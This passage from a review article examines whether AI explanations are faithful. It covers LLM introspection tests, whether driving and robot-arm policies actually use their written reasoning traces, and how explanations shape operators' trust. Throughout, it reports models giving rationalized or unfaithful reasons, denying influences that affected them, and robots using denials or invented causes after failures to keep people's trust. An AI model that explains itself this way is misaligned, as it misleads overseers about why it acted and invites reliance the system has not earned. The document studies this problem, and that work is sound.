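A test of sampling temperature also found no evidence of introspection. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) had models write sentences at low or high temperatures, then judge which setting had produced their own sentences or another model's. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, they were no better at judging their own. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because temperature affects how software picks a word after the network has computed the probabilities. The network never receives the setting, so it has no internal record of it. A robot policy would have the same problem if a separate safety system overrode its commands.

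Some apparent successes at introspection can be explained by the input alone. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examines an experiment in which a prompt contradicted something a model had learned, for example by giving Rome as the capital of France. The model had to predict which of three groups its internal response to the conflict fell into. In one version, Llama 3-70B was right 46% of the time, while a simple classifier given only basic numerical codes for two names, such as "France" and "Rome", was right 50%. The model's score therefore doesn't show that it used its internal state.

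Singh and colleagues regard another study as better controlled. In it, Plunkett and colleagues trained models to give randomly chosen weights to different features when making a decision, and the models then reported those weights accurately. This resembles the experiment in which people stated how much each feature of a home had mattered to them. But the models may have stored a general description of how they decide during training, instead of observing a particular decision. Such a description could help predict what a robot usually does but miss the cause of one unusual stop.

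### Detecting planted states

Lindsey's test is more direct. It plants a concept in a model's activations and checks whether the model detects it. The best models passed about 20% of the time, but they also added details the experiment couldn't verify, such as that the thought seemed "overly intense". So even a correct detection may come with invented details. Lindsey found that the most capable models generally did best, so newer ones may score higher.

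How often a model reports a planted concept depends heavily on the prompt. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) planted concepts in the earlier part of a conversation with a Qwen model with 32 billion weights. By default, the model denied that anything had happened, even though its internal activity contained clear signs of detection, which weakened in the last layers. When the researchers included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, detection rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%. A model's denial that something affected it is therefore poor evidence that it was unaffected.

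Noticing a change is also different from identifying it. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) argues that models detect that something is unusual without having access to what it is. The Qwen result suggests that they have partial access. Qwen's answers carried 1.05 bits of information about which of nine concepts the researchers had planted, compared with the roughly 3.17 bits needed to identify nine equally common concepts perfectly. Detection also varies by concept. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), 242 of 500 concepts had a detection rate of at least 32%.

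Singh and colleagues doubt that these models detect interventions as such. They added trials in which an unusual prompt pushed the model toward a concept but nobody altered its activations. Four openly available models often reported these prompts as planted thoughts, even when the instructions explained the difference. They couldn't repeat the test on Lindsey's models, which are not accessible outside Anthropic. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* is more favorable. It identified components that influence whether a model reports an intervention and where in the text the model places the intervention.

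Singh and colleagues also set a higher standard, which requires a model to represent its own internal states as internal states. They point out that a simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever some internal value got too high could be reliable without meeting that standard. An engineer would still find such a rule useful as a warning light. The more important problem for an engineer is that the tested models often confused an odd input with an internal change. After a robot stops unexpectedly, someone has to find out whether the scene was strange or the network was at fault, and an explainer that can't distinguish the two doesn't help.

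Other studies have compared a model's stated reason or method with evidence of what it did. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which researchers changed the prompt so that the correct option came first in every example question. Models picked up the pattern and favored the first option, but they generally gave other reasons for their choices, like the shoppers who chose the right-most stockings. Lindsey also notes that models can misdescribe how they calculate internally. For instance, a model might reach a sum one way but describe the method taught in school, which it knows from its training data.

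So Sarkar's "cannot" is too strong, since some accounts do depend on internal states. But they don't do so reliably, and nothing in an individual answer shows whether it did.

### No equivalent test on a robot

All of these introspection results come from tests of language models on text. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have repeated those tests on a robot policy.

The same methods could be used to test a robot's explanations. *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) found concepts such as "slow" inside a vision-language-action model (VLA), and activating that concept made the robot's arm move more slowly. That VLA had been trained to output only actions, so the researchers couldn't have asked it why. With a VLA that also outputs text, they could activate "slow", keep the images and the instruction the same, and ask why the arm was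 moving slowly. If it answered "to avoid spilling the water", that would be a rationalization, because the arm slowed down when the researchers activated the concept.

A vaguer answer, such as "something is slowing me down", would be harder to interpret, because the model could have inferred it from camera images of its arm. The experiment would also need runs in which the motors, not the policy, slowed the arm by the same amount. If the answers were the same in both cases, they would contain no information about the cause inside the policy. Singh and colleagues' results suggest adding runs with an unusual camera image but no planted change, to check whether the robot can distinguish a strange scene from a change in its network.

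## Reasoning written before the action and used later as its explanation

An explanation requested after an action may come from a network that no longer has the information behind the decision. Some VLAs avoid this problem by writing a reasoning trace before acting. Anyone who later wants to know why the robot acted can read the stored trace. Although the policy wrote the trace before anything had gone wrong, it may be weaker evidence than it looks, because text can come before an action without affecting it.

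### Two routes from the camera to the action

A policy of this kind writes a trace $z$ based on its observation $o$, which includes the camera images and often the robot's speed and instructions. It then computes an action $a$:

$$\pi(a, z \mid o) = \pi(z \mid o)\;\pi(a \mid z, o).$$

The last term contains both $z$ and $o$, so when the network computes the action, it has the images, the speed and the instructions as well as the trace. Training may have taught it to rely on the other inputs and ignore the trace.

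Suppose the robot in the invented glass door example writes "A person is crossing, so I should stop" and then stops. If the network computed the stop directly from the reflection in the image, the robot would have stopped whatever the trace contained. In that case the trace is a rationalization, even though the robot wrote it before stopping.

As with LINGO-2's commentary, ordinary training doesn't ensure that the action depends on the reasoning, because a network can learn the words and the action separately. The reasoning traces used for training are often rationalizations themselves. For a driving dataset called DriveMind, Song, Huai and colleagues (*More Than Meets the Eye?*, 2025) gave GPT-4.1 a description of each scene and the path the human driver went on to take, and had it explain that path. The prompt included the instruction "your tone should remain predictive" and forbade any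 mention of the known future. The resulting text reads like reasoning that leads to a decision, even though GPT-4.1 wrote it after being given the driver's path.

### Driving without the reasoning

Song and colleagues built DriveMind to find out whether driving models use their reasoning. It contains about 50,000 samples from nuPlan, a collection of recorded human driving. Each sample keeps the camera images, written reasoning and motion data separate so that researchers can leave out any of them. The motion data are the car's current speed and similar readings, its recent positions and its route.

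The researchers trained several versions of Qwen2.5-VL, a model with 7 billion weights, and tested them on 2,800 scenarios. The open-loop score compares the planned path with the human driver's. For the closed-loop score, a simulator carries out the plan, although other road users don't react to it. These are the results for plans three seconds ahead:

| What the model had | Closed-loop score | Open-loop score | Collisions |
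|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, images and motion data | 92.38 | 92.56 | 2.15% |
| Images and motion data | 92.60 | 92.58 | 2.55% |
| Motion data only | 92.54 | 92.92 | 2.45% |
| Reasoning and images, no past positions | 87.93 | 82.82 | 5.09% |
| Reasoning and images, no motion data | 79.19 | 54.56 | 6.58% |

A model that described the scene in detail before planning drove about as well as one that left out the reasoning, and about as well as one that also received no images. But withholding the motion data lowered the closed-loop score by 13 points. The pattern was similar for a second model, LLaVA-1.6, and for OmniDrive, a driving model whose developers had tried to reduce its dependence on motion data.

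After further training by trial and error, the closed-loop score fell slightly, to 91.74. This training rewarded the model for accurate positions and speeds and for using the required format, but not for producing a path that followed from its reasoning, so it didn't specifically encourage the model to connect the two.

### Contradictory decisions and reversed motion

These comparisons involve models with different training, so they can't show whether the model that reasoned used its reasoning. To test this, Song and colleagues changed the reasoning while the model drove, replacing the driving decision at the end of the trace with an incompatible one from another scenario. They kept the images the same and let the model continue to its plan. The closed-loop score fell only from 92.38 to 92.17, though it should have dropped sharply if the model had followed the planted decisions. Replacing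 the images with those of a contradictory scene also had little effect (92.27).

In another test, the researchers left the current motion data unchanged but mirrored the sideways part of the car's past movement, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right. The planned maneuver also changed direction. In every output they inspected from the model that had received the extra training, the reasoning was correct for the scene but the plan contradicted it. For example, the model would give reasons for a left turn and then plan a right turn.

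This is stronger evidence than the paper's measurements of attention. In the final layer, 27% of the attention during planning went to the motion data, 19% to the reasoning and under 2% to the images. The researchers interpret this as almost exclusive reliance on motion data, but 19% is not negligible. Attention to the text also doesn't show that the text changed the path, and replacing the decisions showed that it hardly did, at least on average.

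These results may not hold for larger models, since most of those tested had about 7 billion weights. The researchers also ran a smaller test on GPT-4o, which had no driving training. When they added a false sideways speed equal to 10% of the car's speed, the end of the model's planned path moved by an average of 2.55 m, while its description of the scene stayed correct. Some shift is expected because any planner has to use the car's speed, but this one was 1.35 times what the false speed alone would account for.

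All the tests also used one benchmark, and the results from the model without images show that a model can score well on it by extending the car's past motion, because a car mostly continues what it was already doing over three seconds. A network is unlikely to learn to use a reasoning trace that it doesn't need. The main results lack a version with images but neither reasoning nor motion data, which would have shown whether reasoning helps when a model can't rely on past motion.

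### When only the trace names the goal

A fairer test of whether a policy can use its trace is a task where the trace contains information the policy can't get elsewhere. Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, ran such a test with DeepThinkVLA, a policy for robot arms that writes a new trace before each set of ten movements. They used ten simulated tabletop tasks, such as turning on the stove, that all start from the same scene, so the camera image doesn't reveal which task the robot should do.

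The researchers replaced object names with wrong ones in the instruction, the trace, or both. For example, "Turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box." In the most informative condition, the policy received the wrong instruction and the trace it would have written for the right one.

| Instruction | Trace | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Right | The policy's own | 97.3% |
| Right | The policy's own, with wrong object names | 76.5% |
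| Wrong | The policy's own, based on the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Wrong | The trace for the right instruction | 59.3% |

Each row summarizes 600 attempts. Supplying the right trace raised success from 11.5% to 59.3%, and success improved on all ten tasks. Only the trace named the right goal in this condition, so the policy must have taken the goal from it. However, success was still 38 points below normal, and the researchers had predicted a shortfall of only 5 to 15 points. The policy therefore got less of its information about the goal from the trace than they expected.

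Wrong names in the trace lowered scores by about 20 points on these tasks but by only 3 to 6 points on three other groups of tasks, where the scene determines more of what the robot has to do. In one group, for instance, the robot always puts a bowl on a plate, and language only determines which of two bowls.

Other policies may depend more heavily on their traces. Trinh and colleagues cite an experiment in which a policy called GraspVLA received a trace for one task and an instruction for another. It completed the task in the trace in 94% of trials and never completed the task in the instruction.

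### The same policy with its instruction intact

A later study of DeepThinkVLA seems to contradict these results. In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) replaced the model's reasoning traces in 100 simulated runs but never changed the instruction. The policy succeeded in 86% of runs with its own traces and 89% with corrected ones. It succeeded in 91% when the stated action was reversed (for example, from "grasp" to "release"), 90% with gibberish, and 91% with no trace. None of these differences was statistically significant.

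Editing the reasoning trace changed the arm's gripper command in 19% to 27% of cases. But gibberish changed it in 22% and an empty trace in 19%, so the changes had little to do with what the text meant. Reversing the stated action, which should affect the gripper most, changed the command less often than gibberish did.

The policy's own traces didn't match its movements well either. Most of them included an intention to grasp or release something. The gripper then moved as intended in 9% of cases, moved the opposite way in 15% and hardly moved in 76%. Many of the cases with little movement may be harmless, because an arm that is still approaching an object doesn't need to close its gripper yet. Movement in the opposite direction is harder to explain. When the trace included an intention to release, the gripper closed almost three times as often as it opened.

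Karnik and colleagues also trained a separate model to detect when a reasoning trace was going wrong and steer the policy toward better wording while it generated the trace. This raised the share of correct statements about what the gripper was holding from 69% to 90%, but the success rate over 1,509 runs went from 78.9% to 78.3%. A supervisor reading the improved traces would have had a more accurate description of the scene but would not have been better able to predict what the arm would do.

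The two studies are compatible if the policy uses its trace mainly to resolve what the instruction and the image leave unclear. With the instruction intact, it could usually select its actions without the trace. A test of 100 runs could also easily miss an effect of 3 to 6 points, the size Trinh and colleagues found on most groups of tasks. The same trace can therefore influence the choice of object and have almost no influence on when the gripper closes, so it would be a mistake to label the whole trace faithful or unfaithful.

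### Words that match the driving without controlling it

Many evaluations measure only whether the words and the action agree. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can be misleading. The study compared the driving model ORION with two versions of NVIDIA's Alpamayo in a simulator, first measuring agreement and then replacing the reasoning traces.

ORION had better agreement overall. As it neared an obstacle or a signal, its stated intention to speed up, slow down or hold its speed matched its planned movement in 74% to 100% of cases. Alpamayo 1.5 sometimes did much worse, with only 13% agreement at one stage of its approach to a stopped car. This was partly because Alpamayo braked early and was already crawling while its traces still gave braking as the intended action.

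The researchers then took a trace that ORION had written while braking and inserted it at every step of a run on an empty road. The model planned to cover less distance in 82% of steps, by 0.44 m on average over three seconds. This is weak evidence that the trace controls the car, because shuffling its words at random had practically the same effect (81% and 0.43 m). Replacing the trace with the word "depicts" repeated over and over reduced the planned distance by almost twice as much (0.85 m, with a reduction in 90% of steps). Of the handwritten traces, only the instruction to accelerate made ORION brake more than usual.

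So ORION's text affected its driving, but not through the text's meaning. To show that a trace gives the reason for an action, an experimenter has to check that changing the trace changes the action in the direction the words call for, and that meaningless text doesn't have the same effect.

Alpamayo 1.5 passed this kind of test. On an empty road, inserting a trace about a pedestrian made the car travel 14.9 m less than normal in 5.9 seconds, and inserting one about a stopped car made it travel 20.1 m less. Reinserting the model's own trace made no difference, which rules out the insertion procedure as the cause. On another route, the model kept stopping for speed bumps and animals that weren't there and didn't finish any of its four trials. With a trace containing an instruction to accelerate, it finished every time.

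The simulator's images differed from the real ones Alpamayo was trained on, so it may have relied on words more than usual. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat these effect sizes as upper limits. They also found that the words' influence depended on how visually prominent an obstacle was.

Karnik and colleagues also found, in a different simulator, that changing the model's reasoning changed its driving. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 was approaching a yellow left-turn arrow, but in its trace it cited the green light for traffic going straight as a reason to accelerate. When they substituted a trace that identified the arrow, the model planned to slow toward a stop, and the average distance between its planned path and the correct one fell from 8.83 m to 2.02 m. Steering the model toward correct reasoning reduced collisions from 15.3% to 10.7% in 300 difficult clips. It also more than doubled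 the number of statements about braking, so some of the benefit may have come from generally more cautious driving rather than more accurate reasoning.

### What a fully faithful trace would require

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes faithful reasoning from useful reasoning, which improves the robot's performance. Reasoning can be useful without being faithful. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) argues that reasoning helps robot policies when training on it shapes their internal representations. That benefit could remain even if the policy ignored the reasoning it wrote during a task.

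Foutter and colleagues define a faithful trace by the route that information takes. They divide a driving trace into a description of the scene ($z_1$), a justification ($z_2$) and a maneuver ($z_3$), such as "keep lane" or "turn right." In a fully faithful policy, each step depends only on the step before it:

$$\pi(a, z \mid o) = p(z_1 \mid o)\;p(z_2 \mid z_1)\;p(z_3 \mid z_2)\;p(a \mid z_3).$$

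The observation $o$ now appears only in the first term, so information from the camera can affect the action only through the words.

This definition leads to a test. Suppose an experimenter overwrites step $k$ with some other text $z'$, which the notation $do(z_k = z')$ expresses. For a trace with $K$ steps, a faithful policy must satisfy

$$P(a \mid o,\, z_1, \dots, z_{k-1},\, do(z_k = z')) = \sum_{z_{k+1}, \dots, z_K} p(z_{k+1}, \dots, z_K \mid z')\;p(a \mid z_K).$$

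The left side is the probability of an action after the change. The right side sums the probability of that action over all the ways the remaining steps could follow from the new text, with the action depending only on the last step. The original observation and the earlier steps don't appear on the right, so they can't influence the action any further. If someone overwrites "keep lane" with "turn right," the car must turn right, whatever the camera image shows. At the glass door, overwriting the description with "the doorway is clear" should make the robot drive on.

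Almost no useful policy could fully meet this standard. "Turn right" doesn't specify how sharp the corner is, so the network needs the camera image to compute the path. Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026), in *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, describe a similar mismatch in robot arms, where one written step such as "first complete subtask 1" has to cover many successive movements and provides little guidance for any one of them. Their policy replaces the text with lists of numbers that it generates before acting. This improved success on two real robots, but people can't read the numbers as an explanation. A more realistic standard for written traces would require the text to determine the choice of maneuver, with the image affecting only how it is carried out.

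### Five checks for consistency

Overwriting traces is impractical as a training method, so Foutter and colleagues use a weaker test that needs only the finished trace and the path. It consists of five yes-or-no checks:

- Does the description fit the scene?
- Does the justification fit the description?
- Does the maneuver fit the justification?
- Does the path fit the maneuver?
- Does the path fit the justification?

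Each check scores 1 if the two parts are consistent and 0 if they aren't. The trace's overall score is the product of the five, so a single failure makes it zero. The last check is included because a path can fit a vague maneuver and still contradict the reason given for it.

A faithful trace has to pass all five checks because each step takes its information from the one before. If the maneuver is "yield" but the car accelerates, something other than the word "yield" must have set its speed. An unfaithful trace can also pass, because a policy can compute the action directly from the image and still write a trace that matches it. The trace at the glass door passes every check, although the reflection caused the stop. There is a person in the scene, letting someone through is a good reason to stop, and the robot does stop.

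The argument that passing is necessary also assumes that the judge never makes a mistake and that the policy uses words with their ordinary meanings. ORION's response to "accelerate" makes the second assumption doubtful. The check on the scene also mixes truth with faithfulness. If the robot mistook the reflection for a person and stopped because it had described one, the trace would fail this check but correctly show what the robot had acted on.

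### Rewarding agreement

Training a policy to drive better does not reliably improve its reasoning. Foutter and colleagues compared versions of Alpamayo from before and after a stage of trial-and-error training on 200 samples. An annotator judged whether the two versions' reasoning traces differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. The sideways accuracy of the path improved most reliably when the later version's reasoning was better, but it also improved when neither trace fitted the scene and when the annotator preferred the earlier version's reasoning. At least part of the improvement must therefore have come from something other than better reasoning.

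*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) reports that rewarding good reasoning alone improved the model's reasoning but made its paths less accurate and less consistent with that reasoning. The team therefore also tested adding a reward for consistency between the reasoning and the paths.

Foutter and colleagues turned their five checks into a reward. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro label examples as consistent or inconsistent, trained a smaller model called Pinocchio to imitate its judgments, and used Pinocchio to score a driving model during training. On about 20,000 scenarios from Germany, 61.4% of the driving model's traces passed all five checks, compared with 57.5% for a model rewarded for reasoning like an expert's and 43.4% for one rewarded only for accurate paths. The paper reports these differences as gains of 4% and 18%, meaning percentage points. The, average path error of the model trained with Pinocchio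 was 4.32 m, slightly larger than the 4.17 m of the model rewarded only for accurate paths.

The researchers also had Gemini add hazards, such as a fire or a falling cyclist, to 66 of the scenes. They counted a response as correct if the model recognized the hazard in its reasoning and changed its path because of it. Their model succeeded in 7.6% of cases and Alpamayo 1.5 in 4.6%, so the reported 1.6-fold improvement is based on about five successes compared with three.

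Gemini labeled the training examples, scored the final traces, created the hazards and judged the responses to them. Its labels agreed with the majority of four human annotators in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the check, so its judgments weren't arbitrary. But a model trained to score well with an imitation of Gemini has an advantage when Gemini is the judge.

Adding a hazard changes the image, which can influence the words and the path separately. Both may therefore respond correctly even if the words had no effect on the path. Testing whether the words affect the path requires changing them while keeping the image the same.

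A reward for agreement has the same ambiguity. The policy can earn it by making its path follow the words, or by writing words that fit the path it is going to take anyway. ARMOR, the warehouse model that revised its explanations to fit its verdicts, did something like the latter. Some evidence suggests that such training can strengthen the influence of the words. Nguyen and colleagues found that Alpamayo 1.5, which had further training to make its reasoning and actions agree, responded three to five times as strongly to replaced traces as Alpamayo-R1 did. But Alpamayo 1.5 also had a stronger underlying model and more training data. DeepThinkVLA's training was also meant to make its actions depend on its reasoning, but Karnik and colleagues found little sign that it did.

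### Choosing the action that fits the plan

Another approach enforces agreement between the plan and the movements while the robot is working. In *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a robot arm's policy writes a short plan, such as "pick up the soup," and then proposes ten sequences of movements. A simulator predicts the result of each sequence. GPT-4o checks each predicted final image against the plan, and the robot carries out the first sequence that passes.

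This improved results most when conditions were unfamiliar. On tasks that combined familiar skills in new ways, success was up to 15% higher than with competing methods. When the camera angle and background changed, the method succeeded in 45% of attempts, over 17% more than the next-best method. On familiar tasks, it succeeded in 94% to 97% of attempts.

Wu and colleagues call a policy faithful if its actions reliably produce the outcomes in its plan. Foutter and colleagues are concerned instead with what caused the actions. A policy could reach every outcome in its plans and still choose its movements without using the text.

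The selection step does make the words a cause, though. If the ten candidates stay the same but someone changes the plan from "pick up the soup" to "pick up the butter," different candidates will pass the check, so the robot will probably do something different. This is true whether or not the policy's own network uses the plan. But the check can only choose among the available candidates. When the plan is to pick up the soup, the check changes nothing if all ten candidates do that, and it can't supply the missing movement if none does.

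The plan can explain why the robot picked up the soup and not the butter, but not why the policy wrote "soup". The method also depends on good predictions. In the experiments, which were run in simulation, the software could try each sequence on a copy of the simulated world. A real robot would need a learned model or a detailed virtual copy of its surroundings, and errors in either could cause the method to accept the wrong sequence.

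### Checking paths against stated facts

The clearest way to make words influence an action is to use them in a separate, visible step. In *Seeing Is Not Steering* (November 2026), Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues left a driving planner unchanged and had a separate model write a sheet of facts about each scene, such as the color of the traffic light and the distance to the vehicle ahead. Fixed rules then removed any proposed path that contradicted the sheet, such as one that crossed the stop line at a red light. The planner chose the best of the remaining paths.

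This raised the planner's score on a set of difficult scenes from 41.2 to 43.6. The researchers used two controls to test whether the facts caused the improvement. In one, they gave the rules a fact sheet from a different scene. In the other, they changed the planner's choice in the same frames as the real check did, but took its next-best path without consulting any facts. They also tried the method with exact facts from maps and human annotations.

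| Compared with | Gain with the model's facts (95% interval) | Gain with exact facts (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No fact check | 2.4 (0.1 to 4.7) | 4.4 (2.4 to 6.4) |
| Facts from another scene | 3.5 (1.0 to 5.9) | 4.4 (2.4 to 6.5) |
| Same frames changed without facts | 2.0 (−0.1 to 4.2) | 3.6 (1.7 to 5.6) |

The comparison with shuffled facts shows that the content of the sheet matters, but the difference could arise just because wrong facts do harm. The other control is stricter because it accounts for the possibility that the planner's first choice was poor in those frames and almost any change would have helped. Compared with this control, exact facts clearly helped, but the benefit of the model's facts was uncertain.

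The researchers also gave the facts to a trained network that ranks the proposed paths. Removing the facts changed its choice in more than a third of frames. But it scored no better with them (35.5) than without them (36.7), and the path it chose fitted the fact sheet only about half the time. As with ORION, the text affected the driving, but the driving did not follow from the text's meaning.

The fixed rules leave no doubt about why a path was removed, because the software can record which fact the path contradicted. That record reports the actual reason, since a different fact would have led the software to remove a different path. The recorded fact can still be wrong about the road. The simulator confirmed that the removed path would have failed the corresponding test in only 40% of the 1,221 frames where the rules changed the planner's choice. In some of the other frames, the car may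 have stopped because a green light was mistaken for red, and the record would correctly give the supposed red light as the reason.

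## What explanations do to operators' trust and understanding

An explanation usually gives an operator no sign of whether it reports what caused the robot's behavior or was reconstructed afterward. Researchers have rarely asked people to tell the two apart. Most studies have measured how explanations change people's attitudes to a robot, and some have also tested whether people can then identify what went wrong.

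### Four separate measures

In the invented glass door example, a supervisor who reads "I stopped to let the person through" may be satisfied, feel confident of understanding the stop and trust the robot more, yet still be wrong about the cause. Satisfaction, confidence, trust and correct identification of the cause are therefore separate measures, and results on one are weak evidence about the others. *What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues, 2024) describes a driving experiment by Koo and colleagues in which drivers were safer when the car explained both what it was doing and why, but preferred to hear only why. The studies of Frogger rationales and of explanations that cite a car's goals mostly recorded preferences of this kind.

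Trust can mean an answer on a questionnaire or a decision to rely on the robot. Rosenthal and Carter (2021), in *Impact of Explanation on Trust of a Novel Mobile Robot*, measured both by surveying supervisors and observing how willing they were to do their own task while the robot worked alone. *Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots* (2020) recommends this combination. But even a behavioral measure doesn't show whether trust is *calibrated*, meaning it rises and falls with the robot's actual reliability. To find out, researchers have to vary the robot's reliability or check whether people step in at the right moments.

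### More confident but no more accurate

Robb, Liu and Hastie (2023), in *Explanation Styles for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*, measured participants' confidence separately from whether they correctly identified what a robot had done. Participants watched seven videos of a simulated robot inspecting a gas station. It failed in five of them, for example because its battery was low. After each video, participants chose what had happened from a list and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then read the robot's explanation and answered again. Each participant received only one of five styles of explanation, and the researchers analyzed 238 sets of responses.

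| Style | Content for the low-battery failure | Correct identification after reading | Confidence after reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | The robot's goal | Little change | Little change |
| Action | It could not follow its planned path | Slightly lower, not significant | Little change |
| Action and history | It set off, slowed to a stop and could not continue | Slightly lower, not significant | Higher |
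| Action and circumstances | It could not reach its destination because it had been working hard and was low on power | Higher | Higher |
| Action, history and circumstances | It set off, then slowed to a stop because it was low on power | Higher | Higher |

The third style is worrying. Its example accurately describes the robot's movements but tells a viewer of the video almost nothing new. After reading it, people were more confident but no better at identifying the fault, and they may have become slightly worse. People seem to accept a sequence of events as an explanation even when it leaves out the cause. Adding the circumstances improved both their confidence and their ability to identify the fault.

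The trust questionnaire that participants filled in at the end would not have revealed this problem on its own. Trust was highest in the best-informed group, whose explanations covered action, history and circumstances. It was significantly higher there than in the control and action-only groups, but not significantly higher than in the group with misplaced confidence, whose explanations included history but not circumstances.

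Robb and colleagues wrote all the explanations by hand for faults they had chosen, so the circumstances were always correct. A language model that works from a recording may have only the sequence of events, as in the third style. It could add a plausible but wrong circumstance, and the explanation would still look like one of the two helpful styles. Robb and colleagues did not test this. Their participants were members of the public, and they note that expert operators might prefer shorter explanations.

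### Live displays and text summaries

*A tale of two explanations* (Edmonds, Gao and colleagues, 2019) compared text explanations with displays of a robot's internal decisions. The robot had learned from human demonstrations to open medicine bottles, some with safety caps. One part of its software planned the sequence of steps, and another chose actions based on the forces on its gripper.

The researchers divided 150 people into five groups, and everyone watched the robot succeed once and fail once at opening a bottle. One group received no explanation. Three groups saw a live display of the planned steps, the forces, or both. The fifth group read a summary afterwards, for example that the key actions were pushing and twisting the cap three times each. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they trusted the robot's ability to open a bottle. They then watched a new attempt without any explanation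 and predicted the robot's next action from eight options.

People who watched the robot's planned steps, with or without the forces, trusted it more than those who read the text summary or received no explanation. Seeing only the forces made no significant difference to trust. But people who read the summary predicted the robot's behavior more accurately than those who received no explanation, and not significantly less accurately than those who saw the displays.

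The displays that increased people's trust also didn't match what made the robot succeed. People gained trust from watching the planned steps, but the robot opened bottles most often when it used both parts of its software, and for the bottle with the most complex lock, the forces were more useful than the steps. Someone who judged the robot's ability by the display of steps would be paying attention to the less important part on the hardest task.

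Edmonds and colleagues treat accurate prediction as a second measure of trust. That is questionable, because a person can accurately predict that a robot is about to make a mistake. The robot's ability was the same for every group, so the experiment can't show whether the higher or the lower ratings were better calibrated. No group watched a fake display, and a convincing animation of steps the robot had never planned might have produced just as much trust.

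### A guide robot that sounded certain

Satisfaction and trust can be so closely linked that measuring both adds little. In *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots*, Young, Lian and colleagues (2026) had a four-legged robot lead 12 people along a hallway while a language model described obstacles in phrases of up to eight words. Two were blind or visually impaired, and the others wore eye masks. After each of six walks, participants rated their trust in the robot and their satisfaction with its explanations, and the two ratings had a correlation of 0.949.

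This doesn't show that better explanations cause trust, because a smooth or bumpy walk could have influenced both ratings. The trust questionnaire also included items about the robot's communication, so the two measures partly overlapped. Participants rated how well the explanations helped them understand the robot, but nobody tested whether they had understood it.

When the model received the planned route, its explanations sometimes included a turn that wasn't there. The object detector missed walls and support beams, and some participants had minor collisions with them. One sighted participant noticed a mismatch between the robot's words and its movements and was less satisfied as a result. But both blind participants said that the robot's definite way of speaking made it more trustworthy, and one said that "it wasn't guessing." The model had no instruction to express doubt, so it could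 announce a false turn as confidently as a real one. People who can't check the scene themselves are the most exposed to such errors.

### Messages after a failure

Several recent studies have examined what a robot can say to keep or regain trust after it fails. In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025) had people play a simulated hospital game. In each of 60 rounds, players either sent a robot to deliver medicine or steered it themselves. The robot succeeded 75% of the time when it worked alone. After a failure, it gave a short explanation, a long one, an apology with a promise, or a denial, such as saying the error was in the room information it had received.

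The researchers fitted a statistical model to the choices of 16 participants. The model represents trust as either high or low and estimates how each message changes it.

| Message after a failure | Chance that high trust stays high | Chance that low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | 88% | 0% |
| Short explanation | 83% | 0% |
| Long explanation | 74% | 10% |
| Apology and promise | 67% | 4% |

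Denial preserved trust best but never restored it. A long explanation sometimes restored it, but a successful delivery was about twice as effective (21%). With so few participants, small differences such as 88% versus 83% are uncertain.

Judging by the game's scoring, preserving trust probably did not benefit participants. A successful robot delivery earned 50 points, a failed one lost 100, and steering the robot by hand always earned 30. At a 75% success rate, sending the robot earned $0.75 \times 50 - 0.25 \times 100 = 12.5$ points on average, less than half as much as steering it. The robot would have needed a success rate of about 87% to match steering. Yet participants with high trust sent it on all of the simple deliveries and 91% of the complex ones. Denial was the most effective at keeping people relying too much on the robot.

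The messages were also scripted. The long explanation gave a smudged camera or a faulty power-saving mode as the cause, but the failures were part of a simulation with a fixed success rate. The experiment measured how a stated cause affects trust but did not compare the effects of true and invented causes. Mangalindan and colleagues advise against denial when the robot is at fault.

Blaming something outside the robot seems to work elsewhere too. *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a navigation experiment by Bai and Chen in which explanations citing external factors repaired trust best. Webb, Huang and colleagues ran their own experiment with a firefighting game, in which a robot refused to help the player at a critical moment. One group read only "I'm busy." The other read that the robot first had to help someone evacuate. This explanation was true in the game,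 but the players didn't know it was.

Trust fell sharply in both groups, from about 8 out of 10 to 4.3 without the explanation and 4.7 with it. By the end, it had recovered to 6.2 without the explanation and 7.9 with it. The explanation helped players recover trust but did little to reduce the initial drop. The players had no way to check the explanation, so a false one might have worked as well, but Webb and colleagues didn't test one.

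A robot may not need to explain the cause of a failure. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026), 54 people solved puzzles with a robot arm that was made to fail by freezing for 15 seconds, misplacing a piece or failing to grip one. Afterwards, the robot ignored the failure, said that something might have gone wrong and invited the person to fix it, or named the exact fault. When it named a misplaced piece or a missed grip, it also corrected the mistake.

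For those two failures, people trusted the robot more when it acknowledged the problem than when it carried on silently. They did not trust it significantly more when it named the fault and fixed it than when it gave the vague message. The two may still not be equally good, since a larger study might find a difference and both messages included an apology. But the result suggests that trust ratings are a poor way to find out whether a diagnosis is right, because people gave similar ratings when the robot offered no diagnosis.

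One of the exact diagnoses was made up. After misplacing a piece, the robot said, "I made a wrong decision," although the researchers had programmed it to put the piece there. Participants believed the robot was autonomous, so they would have had no reason to doubt this rationalization. Neither message improved trust after the robot froze. A designer who wanted only high ratings might therefore leave small failures unmentioned, even if an engineer would want to know about them.

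### False and empty explanations

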